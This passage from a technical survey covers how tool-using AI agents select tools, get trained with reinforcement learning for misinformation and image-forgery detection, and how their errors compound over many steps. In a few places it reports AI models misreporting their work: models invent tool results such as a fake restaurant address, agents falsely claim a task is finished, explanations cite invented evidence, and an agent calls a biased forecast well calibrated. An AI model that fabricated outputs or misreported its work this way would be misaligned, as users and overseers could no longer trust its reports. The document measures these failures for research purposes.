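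Both methods choose one subset of tools for a whole benchmark, not for each new input, so the choice depends on the mix of cases in the examples. Suppose a detector raises accuracy by 40 points on posts with distorted pictures and lowers it by 5 points on all others. If 10% of posts have distorted pictures, as in MMFakeBench, the detector lowers overall accuracy by half a point and the method drops it. If the share later rose to 30%, the detector would raise overall accuracy by 8.5 points, but it would no longer be in the toolkit.

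T2Agent's toolkits differ in this way. The subset it used on MMFakeBench lacks the reverse image search it had on AMG, so a system that kept that subset could not directly date the Lisbon photograph. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that scarce or biased examples can produce a poor subset, and they suggest choosing tools separately for each question as future work.

### Finding tools for each request

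With hundreds of tools, one subset is unlikely to suit every request, and sending all the definitions each time is expensive. If each definition takes 150 tokens, 500 tools add 75,000 tokens to each request. Developers can instead use retrieval, in which code compares a query with the tools' descriptions and offers the model only the closest matches. The comparison usually relies on embeddings, which Test-Time Tool Evolution also uses to find existing functions.

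Code can run the tool search once, using the user's request as the query, or the model can call the search as a tool and write its own queries. The second option is more flexible. If a user asks "Is this post true?", a search on those words could easily miss the reverse image search tool, because the question doesn't mention earlier copies of a picture. A model that has already examined the Lisbon post can search for "find where a photo first appeared", and try different words if the results don't help.

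Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, tested this second design with 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. They started from 5,588 server listings and removed servers that needed access keys, so other researchers could run the same toolkit. The benchmark's 95 everyday tasks cover areas such as office work, travel and shopping, and most need several tools.

The agent works in a ReAct loop and can either search for tools or run one. Each search returns the five tools with the highest scores, and the score combines two similarities to the query, one for the server's description and one for the tool's:

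score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool).

If the server's similarity is 0.8 and the tool's is 0.5, the score is (0.8 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.32. The formula treats the two similarities alike, so a good match on either can partly make up for a weak match on the other.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each run had completed its task, using a list of points that a correct solution must cover. It agreed with human judges about 80% of the time. In 45% of the judging errors that Mo and colleagues analyzed, the judge accepted the agent's incorrect claim that it had finished.

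The table gives results for six of the 12 models, all from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tools used per task | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.9% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.5% | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 48.4% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Mo and colleagues observe that models combining more tools tended to complete more tasks. Frequent searching was not enough, since GPT-5 searched almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4 but completed far fewer tasks. These scores are too old to be a good guide to current models, but the kinds of failure are still informative.

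Retrieval errors caused nearly half of the failures by the two Claude models. In these cases, the model wrote a reasonable query but the search missed a suitable tool. For example, a query about converting a YouTube video to MP3 might not match a tool whose description refers to extracting audio tracks. Other failures started with a bad query, such as a request for one tool to summarize the news and save it as a PDF, when the toolkit had a separate tool for each. In still others, the model found the right tool but called it incorrectly. The two models failed only 48 runs between them, so the exact shares are uncertain.

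Offering more search results helped only up to a point. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 64.2% with one tool per search and 78.9% with either five or ten. Mo and colleagues attribute the plateau to the search method, which failed to find more of the suitable tools in the toolkit. Another possible reason is that the model can search again, so it doesn't need every useful tool in one list. A different embedding model made little difference, with 76.8% success.

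The benchmark has no run in which the model is given all 527 tool definitions at once. It therefore shows how tool search fails, but not whether an agent is more accurate with search than with the whole toolkit.

### Grouping tools behind a simpler interface

Another way to shorten the list is to combine tools. *HTAA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts related tools behind an "agent tool", a small agent that runs the tools in its group and returns a summary. The list offered to the main model, or planner, then has one entry for the whole group. Simple, independent tools stay on the planner's list as they are, because wrapping them would add delay for no benefit.

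A developer can group tools with similar functions by hand, or a language model can rate how much each tool would benefit from being wrapped, based on how often the planner needs it and how often the planner makes mistakes with it. In the Lisbon example, one "picture history" tool could run the reverse image search, open the article and return "published in 2019, shows another city", so the planner would make one call instead of the original agent's two.

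Huang and colleagues tested grouping on two sets of long tasks. The tasks in InfoVerify, which comes from a Chinese ride-hailing company, involve checking whether map listings are correct, for example whether a business has moved. Each task needs about ten tools. Extended BFCL has 200 simulated tasks that need an average of 9.4 rounds of tool calls. The table gives accuracy without and with grouping, and the reduction in tokens.

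| Planner | InfoVerify | Extended BFCL | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% → 35.1% | 70.5% → 71.0% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 29.8% → 31.8% | 58.5% → 61.0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 34.9% → 34.9% | 39.0% → 39.5% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3% → 33.8% | 36.0% → 39.0% | 41% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 24.5% → 32.9% | 26.0% → 36.0% | 15% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 20.7% → 20.6% | 47.0% → 48.5% | 25% |

The effect on accuracy is mixed. ToolACE-2-8B, a small model trained for tool use, gained 8 to 10 points on both sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 13 points on InfoVerify but completed only one more task on Extended BFCL. Several of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. The token savings are more consistent, but the agent tools' own model calls would offset some of them if the counts cover only the planner.

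Training improved accuracy more than grouping did. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a planner on worked examples, its InfoVerify accuracy rose from 32.3% to 50.7% without grouping. Adding grouping then raised it to 53.9%.

Grouping tools also hides information from the planner. If the "picture history" tool returns only "earlier copy found", the planner doesn't receive the date or the place and can't check whether the inner agent misread the article. A developer who groups tools should decide which facts every summary must contain.

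### When no offered tool fits

Any method of shortening the list can remove a tool the request needs. The model should then report that it can't do the task with the tools it has, or search again. But it may produce a tool hallucination, in which it calls a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't fit, invents arguments, or makes up the output.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 296 tools and requests that a model can't answer without the matching tool. In the no-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has none. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used a restaurant tool and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the distractor test, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged whether each response was a hallucination.

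The next table gives the hallucination rates for standard models and for versions that reason at length before answering.

| Model | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Distractor, standard | Distractor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
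| Kimi K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

Every model in the table hallucinated more often with a wrong tool than with no tool. This is a problem for retrieval, because a failed search typically leaves the model with several wrong tools. But some of the difference may come from the prompts. The distractor prompt includes an instruction to call functions if needed, while the no-tool prompt only instructs the model to be a helpful assistant.

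The reasoning versions did worse in every pair. The two Qwen3 comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning, because the same model runs with reasoning switched on or off. For both models, the effect is small in the no-tool test, with four extra hallucinations in 296 requests for Qwen3-8B. In the distractor test, it is large for Qwen3-8B and small for Qwen3-32B.

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on tasks that require tools. The model got better at those tasks, but its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% in the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% in the distractor test. When they trained it without reasoning before each call, the rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. They conclude that the reasoning is closely associated with the increase. That is plausible, but the version with reasoning also learned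 the task much better, with a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28. Some of the extra hallucination could come from having learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward, since a suitable tool was always available in the training tasks.

Neither of the two remedies tried on this model solved the problem. Telling the model to use only the tools provided lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses, in which the good response admitted that a tool was missing or called an available one, lowered the rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two remedies on one small model. Kimi K2's much lower rates show that a capable model can avoid most of these errors, at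 least when it has no tools.

### Detecting a bad call before it runs

Ordinary code can catch some of these errors by rejecting calls to tools that aren't on the list and calls that lack a required argument. It can't easily detect that a calculator is the wrong tool for a weather question, or that the model took the wrong number from the user's message.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tried to detect such errors from the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while generating text. Their method takes the states from the model's last layer at three places in the call: the start of the tool's name, the arguments (averaged) and the closing bracket. A small neural network uses these states to estimate the probability that the call is wrong. If the probability is too high, the code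 can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again. The model computes these states anyway, so the check adds very little computation.

To train and test the detector, the researchers compared models' tool calls with the reference calls in an existing dataset, which were mostly calls to various calculators. They counted a call as wrong if the tool or the arguments differed from the reference.

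| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Wrong calls caught | Alarms that were correct | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

The internal states clearly contain some information about errors, but the detector misses many errors. With GPT-OSS-20B, it let through almost half of the wrong calls. With Qwen-7B, two thirds of its alarms were false, and it was less accurate than a program that accepts every call. Yin and colleagues also found a weak signal in their small trained model, where a simple classifier on the later layers distinguished correct responses from hallucinated ones with just over 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

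Sampling the same call three times and checking whether the results agree worked better overall. In tests by Healy and colleagues, it was about 94% accurate with all three models, and almost all the calls it flagged were wrong. It caught 79% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong calls and 73% of Llama's, but only 45% of Qwen's. Healy and colleagues claim that the internal detector catches more errors than sampling for every model, but they compare averages over correct and wrong calls. When only wrong calls are counted, the internal detector catches more than sampling only for Qwen.

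Sampling multiplies the compute needed for each call, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. It makes most sense for calls that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting a file. A wrong web search usually wastes only a little time, so a simple check or none at all may be enough.

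## Training a model to choose tools and stop

Without training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled fewer MMFakeBench posts correctly with nine tools than with none. A developer can respond by offering fewer tools or by training the model to use them. Training changes the model's parameters and therefore its policy, while prompting changes neither. A trained agent can still take different steps on different posts, but it makes one pass through each post, whereas T2Agent's tree search tries out alternatives. The developer trains the model once instead of running a search on every post.

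Li and colleagues trained MM-VeriAgent in this way, starting from the same model and the same nine tools. At each turn, the model either names a tool or gives its final answer, and the code allows at most three tool calls. The answer contains a verdict of real or fake, the kind of falsehood, the supporting tool results and a short explanation.

A call consists only of the tool's name, because each tool always receives the same inputs from the post. The model can choose Google search, for example, but can't write the query. This leaves only 586 possible sequences of up to three different tools, including calling none.

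### Examples first, then rewards

The first stage is supervised training. GPT-5-mini worked through posts with the nine tools, and Qwen learned to reproduce its trajectories on 8,000 of those posts. This teaches Qwen the format of a tool call and a basic routine. But imitation doesn't reward Qwen for finding a better sequence of tool calls than GPT-5-mini's, and GPT-5-mini chose the right label only 57.1% of the time with these tools.

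The second stage, reinforcement learning, used another 2,000 posts. The model makes four runs on each post, and code scores each run with the reward

R = 0.3V + 2S + 2SE + 0.3F.

V is 1 if the verdict of real or fake is correct, S is 1 if the kind of falsehood is correct, and F is 1 if the answer has the right format. Otherwise each is 0. E is the number of evidence items found in both the model's citations and a reference set, divided by the number found in either. Because the formula multiplies E by S, the model earns nothing for good evidence if it gets the kind of falsehood wrong.

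The training method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each run with the other runs on the same post, using the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes four runs on the Romney post, whose correct label is "mismatch". The mean reward is 2.275 and the standard deviation is 1.86.

| Run | Answer | Evidence overlap E | Reward | Advantage |
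|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake, mismatch | 1 | 4.6 | +1.25 |
| 2 | Fake, mismatch | 0.5 | 3.6 | +0.71 |
| 3 | Fake, image distortion | Not counted | 0.6 | −0.90 |
| 4 | Real | Not counted | 0.3 | −1.06 |

Training then makes the tool calls and text of runs 1 and 2 more likely and those of runs 3 and 4 less likely. The tools' output is left out of this adjustment because the model didn't write it. Two other terms in the objective limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference version.

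If all four runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the post. A model that almost always fails would so learn slowly, which is one reason to train it on examples first. *FactGuard* (2026) uses the same two stages to detect misinformation in videos, and its examples show when the model needs outside evidence.

Run 3 correctly identified the post as fake, but its reward was only 0.3 higher than that of run 4, which labeled the post real. The reward depends almost entirely on naming the right kind of falsehood.

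### Storing the tools' output

Several of the nine tools are slow detection models. With live tools, rollouts, or practice runs, took 40.3 seconds per post. Li and colleagues cut this to 6.5 seconds with a cache. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5-mini worked through every training post five times while code saved the output of each tool it called. During training, the code retrieved the saved output by post and tool name. After five passes, the cache covered every call the model made.

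Building the cache also takes time, since it requires five passes over the posts before training. Training makes four runs per post, so the cache saves tool calls only if training goes over the posts more than once or the developer reuses it for other experiments.

The shortcut is valid because the tools are stateless (earlier calls don't change what a tool returns) and their inputs are fixed. Many other agents don't meet these conditions. In *TVCACHE*, Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that reads a file, changes it and reads it again. Both reads use the same command, so a cache that matched only the command would return the old text the second time.

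Their own cache reuses a result only if the entire sequence of earlier calls matches, although it can ignore calls in this comparison that a developer has marked as changing nothing. In tests on terminal, database and video tasks, it supplied the results for up to 70% of calls.

Letting the model write its own queries would cause a different error in MM-VeriAgent. A cache lookup by tool name alone might return results about Paul Ryan for a search about the USS Wisconsin. To prevent this, the code would have to match the query too, and fewer calls would find a cached result. Google search is a borderline case for caching even with a fixed query, because its results change over time. After training, the agent may receive different pages for the same caption than the ones in the cache.

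### What the training achieved

The next table gives accuracy on MMFakeBench's four labels. All versions use Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same nine tools.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Supervised, 8,000 posts | 59.6% |
| Supervised, 10,000 posts | 59.8% |
| Supervised, 8,000 posts, then reinforcement learning on 2,000 | 70.4% |

The last two versions learned from the same 10,000 posts. Using the final 2,000 as extra examples added 0.2 points, or two posts in a test set of 1,000, while using them for reinforcement learning added 10.8 points. This is strong evidence that the method mattered more than the extra data, although reinforcement learning probably used more computation per post. Imitation may have stalled near 60% because the teacher was no better than that.

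Li and colleagues also point out that the trained agent beat its teacher, 70.4% to 57.1%, and conclude that it learned a genuine tool-use policy. But the agent was better only at naming the kind of falsehood, which the reward emphasized. At the simpler task of telling real from fake, the teacher with the same tools was right 85.7% of the time and the agent 83.2%.

Part of that skill may be knowledge of the benchmark's conventions. A model trained on 10,000 labeled posts can learn how the benchmark labels cases like the Santana post, but GPT-5-mini had no such training.

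The agent depends on its tools. Accuracy fell to 58.3% without the image captioner, its only tool for comparing picture and caption, to 63.1% without the text tools and to 67.2% without the image detectors. But the experiments don't include a version of Qwen trained on the same posts without tools, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 26.0% comes from learning the task and how much from learning to use tools.

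Comparisons with other systems are harder to interpret, because several things change at once.

| System | Four labels | Real or fake |
|---|---|---|
| T2Agent with GPT-4o | 75.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, direct prompting | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| MM-VeriAgent | 70.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct prompting | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| SCPO, another trained 7B model | 66.0% | Not reported |

GPT-5.5's lead over MM-VeriAgent is 14 posts in 1,000. With a test set of this size, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the two are effectively tied. The result shows that a small model with tools and training for one benchmark can match a much larger general model. But GPT-5.5 had neither the tools nor the labeled examples, so we can't conclude that training is better than using a larger model.

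T2Agent's lead of 49 posts is less likely to be due to chance. But T2Agent used a stronger model, different tools and a search on every post, any of which could explain the lead. Running the tree search with Qwen, or training a stronger model on the nine tools, would help separate these explanations.

MM-VeriAgent should use fewer resources than a search that makes several attempts, but it still needs live tools for new posts because the cache covers only training posts. Li and colleagues report the trained agent's accuracy but not how many tools it calls per post, so it's unclear how well it learned to stop early.

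Researchers also split MMFakeBench in different ways, and scores from different splits aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues apparently swapped the original validation and test sets, training on the 10,000 posts that Liu and colleagues meant for testing. If so, they tested on the same 1,000 posts as T2Agent's developers. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses a third split, with 8,800 posts for training and 2,200 for testing.

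### Why choosing one detector is not enough

Detecting synthetic or edited pictures might need less planning if a system can pick the most suitable detector for each picture and accept its answer. *UniShield* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a router to do this. One model sorts the picture into one of four categories: edited photographs, edited documents, altered faces and fully generated images. A second model then chooses between two detectors for that category, one that looks for implausible content and one that looks for low-level traces.

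UniShield runs only one detector per image to avoid conflicting results. On generated images, it was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a majority vote among detectors. But always using the low-level detector on these images scored 92.7%, so choosing between the two detectors added only 1.5 points.

*FACT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why knowing an image's category is not enough to choose a detector. On a mix of real images and images generated by Z-Image Turbo, the detector SDAIE was right every time, while the detector Veritas scored 35%. When the generated images came from GPT-Image-1, SDAIE scored 36% and Veritas 76%. A router that only recognizes both kinds as "fully generated" has no basis for choosing a different detector for each. An agent that can run a second check after reading the first result has a better chance of classifying both correctly.

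Their system, FACT, has 13 tools: five detectors and eight simple measurements of properties such as noise, compression and texture. It learns to use them in three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 examines labeled pictures with the tools, following written instructions. It then reviews its mistakes and proposes new instructions. Code keeps a revision only if it improves accuracy on a separate batch of pictures.
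2. GPT-5.1 applies the final instructions to training pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, learns to reproduce its tool calls and its decisions to stop, with the true label as the final answer.
3. The small model continues with GRPO, using a reward that charges for tool calls.

In step 3, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1 and "uncertain" scores 0. The code subtracts penalties for invalid calls and badly formatted answers, and 0.01 times the total cost of the tools. A correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so a call that costs one unit is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than half a percentage point.

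GRPO can magnify the effect of this small tool penalty. Suppose four runs on an easy picture are all correct and incur tool penalties of 1, 1, 2 and 3 units. Their rewards differ by at most 0.02, but dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training then strongly favors the runs with smaller penalties. On a harder picture, where some runs are right and others wrong, correctness largely determines the advantages and the penalty has little effect. The model can therefore learn to stop early on easy pictures and keep looking on difficult ones.

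Chen and colleagues tested FACT on two image sets of their own, STD3K (3,200 images) and NewGen-900 (900 images). Each set is half real and half synthetic. The synthetic images in NewGen-900 come from nine recent generators whose output was not in FACT's training data.

| System | STD3K | NewGen-900 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote of the five detectors | 73.0% | 75.3% |
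| GPT-5.1, direct | 87.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with tools and learned instructions | 89.4% | 75.1% |
| Small model after step 2 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| Small model after step 3 | 91.4% | 82.4% |

Reinforcement learning changed FACT's accuracy by at most about half a point but raised MM-VeriAgent's by 10.8 points. A likely reason is that FACT's examples were better, since GPT-5.1 followed tested instructions and every example ended with the true label. Step 3 mainly reduced tool calls. Adding the charge for tools to the reward cut their average cost by 11%, with one more mistake in 900 pictures.

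FACT also beat the best published results on four public benchmarks. On one, it scored 98.8% against UniShield's 94.2%. But one of FACT's five detectors, Community Forensics, scored 96.8% by itself, so better tools could account for more than half of that lead.

A majority vote is also a weak baseline, because it gives poor detectors the same weight as good ones. *EvoGuard* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4B model trained to choose among four detectors with stronger baselines. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on synthetic ones, over three benchmarks.

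| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full EvoGuard | 92.7% |
| Best detector alone | 92.0% |
| Weighted vote | 91.1% |
| Only one round of tool calls | 90.7% |
| Always run all four detectors | 89.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 76.2% |

Letting the agent seek more evidence after the first results raised its score by two points. Running every detector worked less well than choosing among them, presumably because weak detectors added misleading results. But the full agent scored less than one point higher than the best detector, MIRROR, used alone. When one tool is that good, a developer may not need an agent, at least until new generators produce output that the tool misses.

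### Matching the tool to the forgery

ForenAgent, the system in *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), classifies pictures as authentic, synthetic or tampered. It has 12 low-level forensic tools and can write code to crop or enhance a picture. GPT-4.1 generated the training examples, and the developers kept only those that reached the correct label and, for tampered pictures, named the forged object. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples and then with GRPO. The test set has 700 pictures of each kind.

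| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct | 51.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with the tools | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the same pictures, no tools | 79.7% |
| Effort, the best specialized detector tested | 81.2% |
| ForenAgent without reinforcement learning | 81.4% |
| ForenAgent without the examples | 78.7% |
| ForenAgent | 89.5% |

Unlike MM-VeriAgent's experiment, this one includes a model trained without tools. That model, a version of Qwen, scored well above GPT-4.1 with tools, so much of ForenAgent's lead over prompted models comes from learning the task. Adding tools and supervised examples together raised Qwen's score by less than two points. The larger gain came with reinforcement learning, but the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning without tools, so tool use may not account for the full 9.8 points.

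ForenAgent made about three tool calls per synthetic image and four per tampered one. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as adapting to difficulty. Their reward may have encouraged the difference, since its bonus for cropping depends on the agent's verdict. It also includes a bonus for using forensic tools before cropping, so the developers partly specified the procedure that the model learned.

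In *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the best tool depends on the forgery. They ran 22 tools on forged pictures and the originals and checked which tool best located the altered area. The table shows how often the best tool came from each of three of their seven tool groups.

| Dataset | Compression | Noise | Traces of AI generation |
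|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSplice (spliced JPEG pictures) | 75.7% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| FantasticReality (composite pictures) | 6.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |
| OpenForensics (altered faces) | 40.7% | 7.7% | 31.1% |
| DocTamper (altered documents) | 1.2% | 39.8% | 23.2% |

Choosing the wrong tool can be worse than using none. Tan and colleagues' agent, ATAR, had an average F1 of 78.5 on six sets of edited photographs that were not in the training data. A version without tools scored 75.1. A version with randomly chosen tools scored 72.6 because the model treated irrelevant highlights in the tools' output as evidence.

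Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse at choosing tools. After supervised training, it picked one of the three best tools for a picture 41.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning lowered this to 38.6%. So many choices failed that the model settled on a few general-purpose tools. Tan and colleagues fixed this by having the code silently replace some of the model's early choices with better ones, then phasing out the replacements. The model then picked a top-three tool 72.0% of the time. On pictures with copied and pasted regions, it chose the copy-detection tool 43% of the time, up from 18%.

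These agents can detect forgeries accurately and still reason badly. When the reward no longer included reasoning quality, F1 fell by only 0.6 points, but the share of correctly detected forgeries whose explanations contained invented evidence rose from 7.2% to 21.6%. The exact rates are somewhat less reliable because the model that judged the explanations had also supplied the training rewards, though human reviewers agreed with it reasonably well on a sample of 50.

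### When the task or the tools change

Developers can add a category to a prompted agent by changing its instructions, but they would have to retrain MM-VeriAgent. MM-VeriAgent has no label for an old photograph with a new date, which is one of AMG's categories, and no reverse image search to detect such a photograph. Its best available answer for the Lisbon flood post would be "mismatch", and it might have no evidence for that answer.

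Adding a tool for a task the agent already knows is easier. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of EvoGuard with two or three detectors, then added the missing ones afterward with only a brief description. Accuracy rose in every case and came close to that of an agent trained with all four. The test was favorable because the added tools always included MIRROR, which was so much better than the others that an agent could gain a lot just by following it.

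MM-VeriAgent has been tested less broadly than the image agents. Li and colleagues tested it only on MMFakeBench, where training and test posts come from the same collection. ForenAgent's accuracy fell from 89.5% on its own benchmark to 83.1% on another, although it still beat every other system tested there. MM-VeriAgent's accuracy could fall by more or less than that on real posts, which would have a different mix of falsehoods and images from different generators.

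All these agents also inherit their tools' errors, and training can make this harder to notice. A trained policy reflects how reliable each tool was on the training data. If a new generator defeats DFFreq, the detector that scored 94% in Li and colleagues' admission test, the agent may keep relying on it until someone retrains the agent or replaces the tool. Checking with a second detector helps only if the new generator doesn't defeat that one too.

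Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on tool tasks made a small model much more likely to invent tool results when it had no suitable tool. MM-VeriAgent was trained with all nine tools available, and its published tests don't measure whether it invents evidence when one is missing.

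## How errors build up over steps and repeated runs

MM-VeriAgent makes at most three tool calls per post, so it has few chances to go wrong. The banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) take 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. Even a small chance of error at each step can make failure more likely than success over that many steps.

### The reliability of a chain

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and they fail independently of one another. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then the product of the step probabilities:

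R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a task takes ten independent steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

Retries help a lot. Suppose a check notices 80% of failures and the system then tries the step once more. A step can now succeed on the first try or after a noticed failure, so its probability of success is

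0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972.

Ten such steps succeed with probability 0.972¹⁰ = 0.75. The table compares this with some variations.

| At each of ten steps | Step succeeds | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 0.900 | 0.35 |
| One retry, 80% of failures noticed | 0.972 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited retries, 80% noticed | 0.978 | 0.80 |
| One retry, all failures noticed | 0.990 | 0.90 |
| One retry, 80% noticed, but half of all failures recur on the second try | 0.936 | 0.52 |

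Unlimited retries add little because the check missed most of the remaining failures, so improving the check prevents more failures than adding attempts.

The 0.75 figure assumes that steps fail independently, that the check never rejects a correct result, that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and that a failed step does no lasting damage. The last assumption is reasonable for a web search but not for a refund sent to the wrong customer, because retrying doesn't undo the first payment.

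The independence assumption fails when errors share a cause. A model that misreads a picture once will probably misread it again on a retry. If the same model does the checking, it may also accept its own mistake, as T2Agent did with the Andy Murray post.

Within a single chain, however, shared causes of error can make the result more reliable than the product rule predicts. If each of ten steps is right on 90% of posts and they all fail on the same 10%, the whole chain is also right 90% of the time, while the product rule predicts about 35%. The rule also gives too low a figure when some steps don't matter. In the Lisbon workflow, a useless web search would probably do no harm, because the reverse image search had already found the 2019 copy. Developers therefore can't calculate a system's reliability from step scores alone and have to measure complete runs.

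### Checks that miss errors or raise false alarms

The 80% in the example is made up, but Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, measured how often automatic checks detect real failures. They recorded 72 runs of two agents that answer questions about a retailer's supply chain by querying databases. Of these runs, 33 contained at least one failure. A language model then judged the recordings in two setups, one using the full trace, with every tool call and result, and the other using the answer's text and some added context.

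| The judge received | Failures caught | False alarms on sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 30 of 33 | 4 of 39 |
| Mainly text | 29 of 33 | 19 of 39 |

The two setups caught almost the same number of failures, but the false alarms matter for retries. If the check catches a share d of failures and wrongly rejects a share f of correct results, one retry gives

p′ = p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)d] × p = p + p(1 − p)(d − f).

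The first term covers correct results that the check accepts, and the second covers everything the system redoes. A retry improves the step only if d, the rate at which the check catches failures, is larger than f, the rate at which it raises false alarms. If f is larger, retrying makes results worse on average.

With the rates from the table and p = 0.9, ten steps all succeed with probability 0.76 using the full-trace check and 0.51 using the text check. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues judged whole runs rather than single steps. But they show why a developer should measure false alarms before adding automatic retries.

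The trace helps the judge most when an agent uses the wrong tools or skips a necessary one. The judge caught eight of nine such failures with the trace, but only one with the text. Verdicts also varied between repeated runs. In a separate test with three judge models, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues judged each recording five times. On average, all five verdicts agreed for 82% of cases with the trace and 92% with the text. They consider this consistency good enough for finding patterns of failure during development, but not for deciding automatically whether to release a new version.

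Human review can also miss errors. The reviewer initially passed nine of the 33 failed runs, then changed their labels after automatic checks flagged them. In four of the nine, the agent had described a forecast as well calibrated when the data showed a consistent bias, and the reviewer accepted the description.

### Serial, parallel and feedback arrangements

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) gives formulas for the reliability and average running time of common arrangements of components. Each component has a reliability ρ, the probability that its output is acceptable, and takes time T. The last column gives an example where both components have a reliability of 0.9.

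| Arrangement | Reliability | Average time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | ρ₁ρ₂ | E[T₁] + E[T₂] | 0.81 |
| Parallel, both outputs necessary | ρ₁ρ₂ | E[max(T₁, T₂)] | 0.81 |
| Parallel, one correct output enough | 1 − (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂) | E[max(T₁, T₂)] | 0.99 |
| Feedback, K rounds | (ρ₁ρ₂)ᴷ | K(E[T₁] + E[T₂]) | 0.53 for K = 3 |

These formulas also assume that failures are independent. The 0.99 for parallel components further requires a way to tell which output is correct. If one detector labels an image "synthetic" and another labels it "authentic", one of them is right, but the system can't use that answer without knowing which one it is.

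The feedback formula applies when both components must produce correct outputs in every round, as when an agent changes a customer's booking three times and each change builds on the last. Developers usually add feedback to make a system more reliable, but in these cases it makes the system less reliable because every extra round is another chance to fail.

A different formula applies to a loop that repairs errors by producing an answer, checking it, and trying again until the answer is correct. If the check is perfect and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the loop succeeds within K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 0.9, the probability of success within three attempts is 0.999.

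Many loops fall between these cases because they revise the answer without knowing whether it is already correct. Suppose each revision fixes a wrong answer with probability r = 0.5 and spoils a correct one with probability s = 0.1. If 60% of first drafts are correct, one revision raises accuracy to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If 90% are correct, one revision lowers accuracy to 0.86. With more rounds, accuracy approaches r/(r + s) ≈ 0.83 in both cases. A revision loop that helped a weak model can therefore harm a stronger one, unless the stronger model also spoils fewer correct answers.

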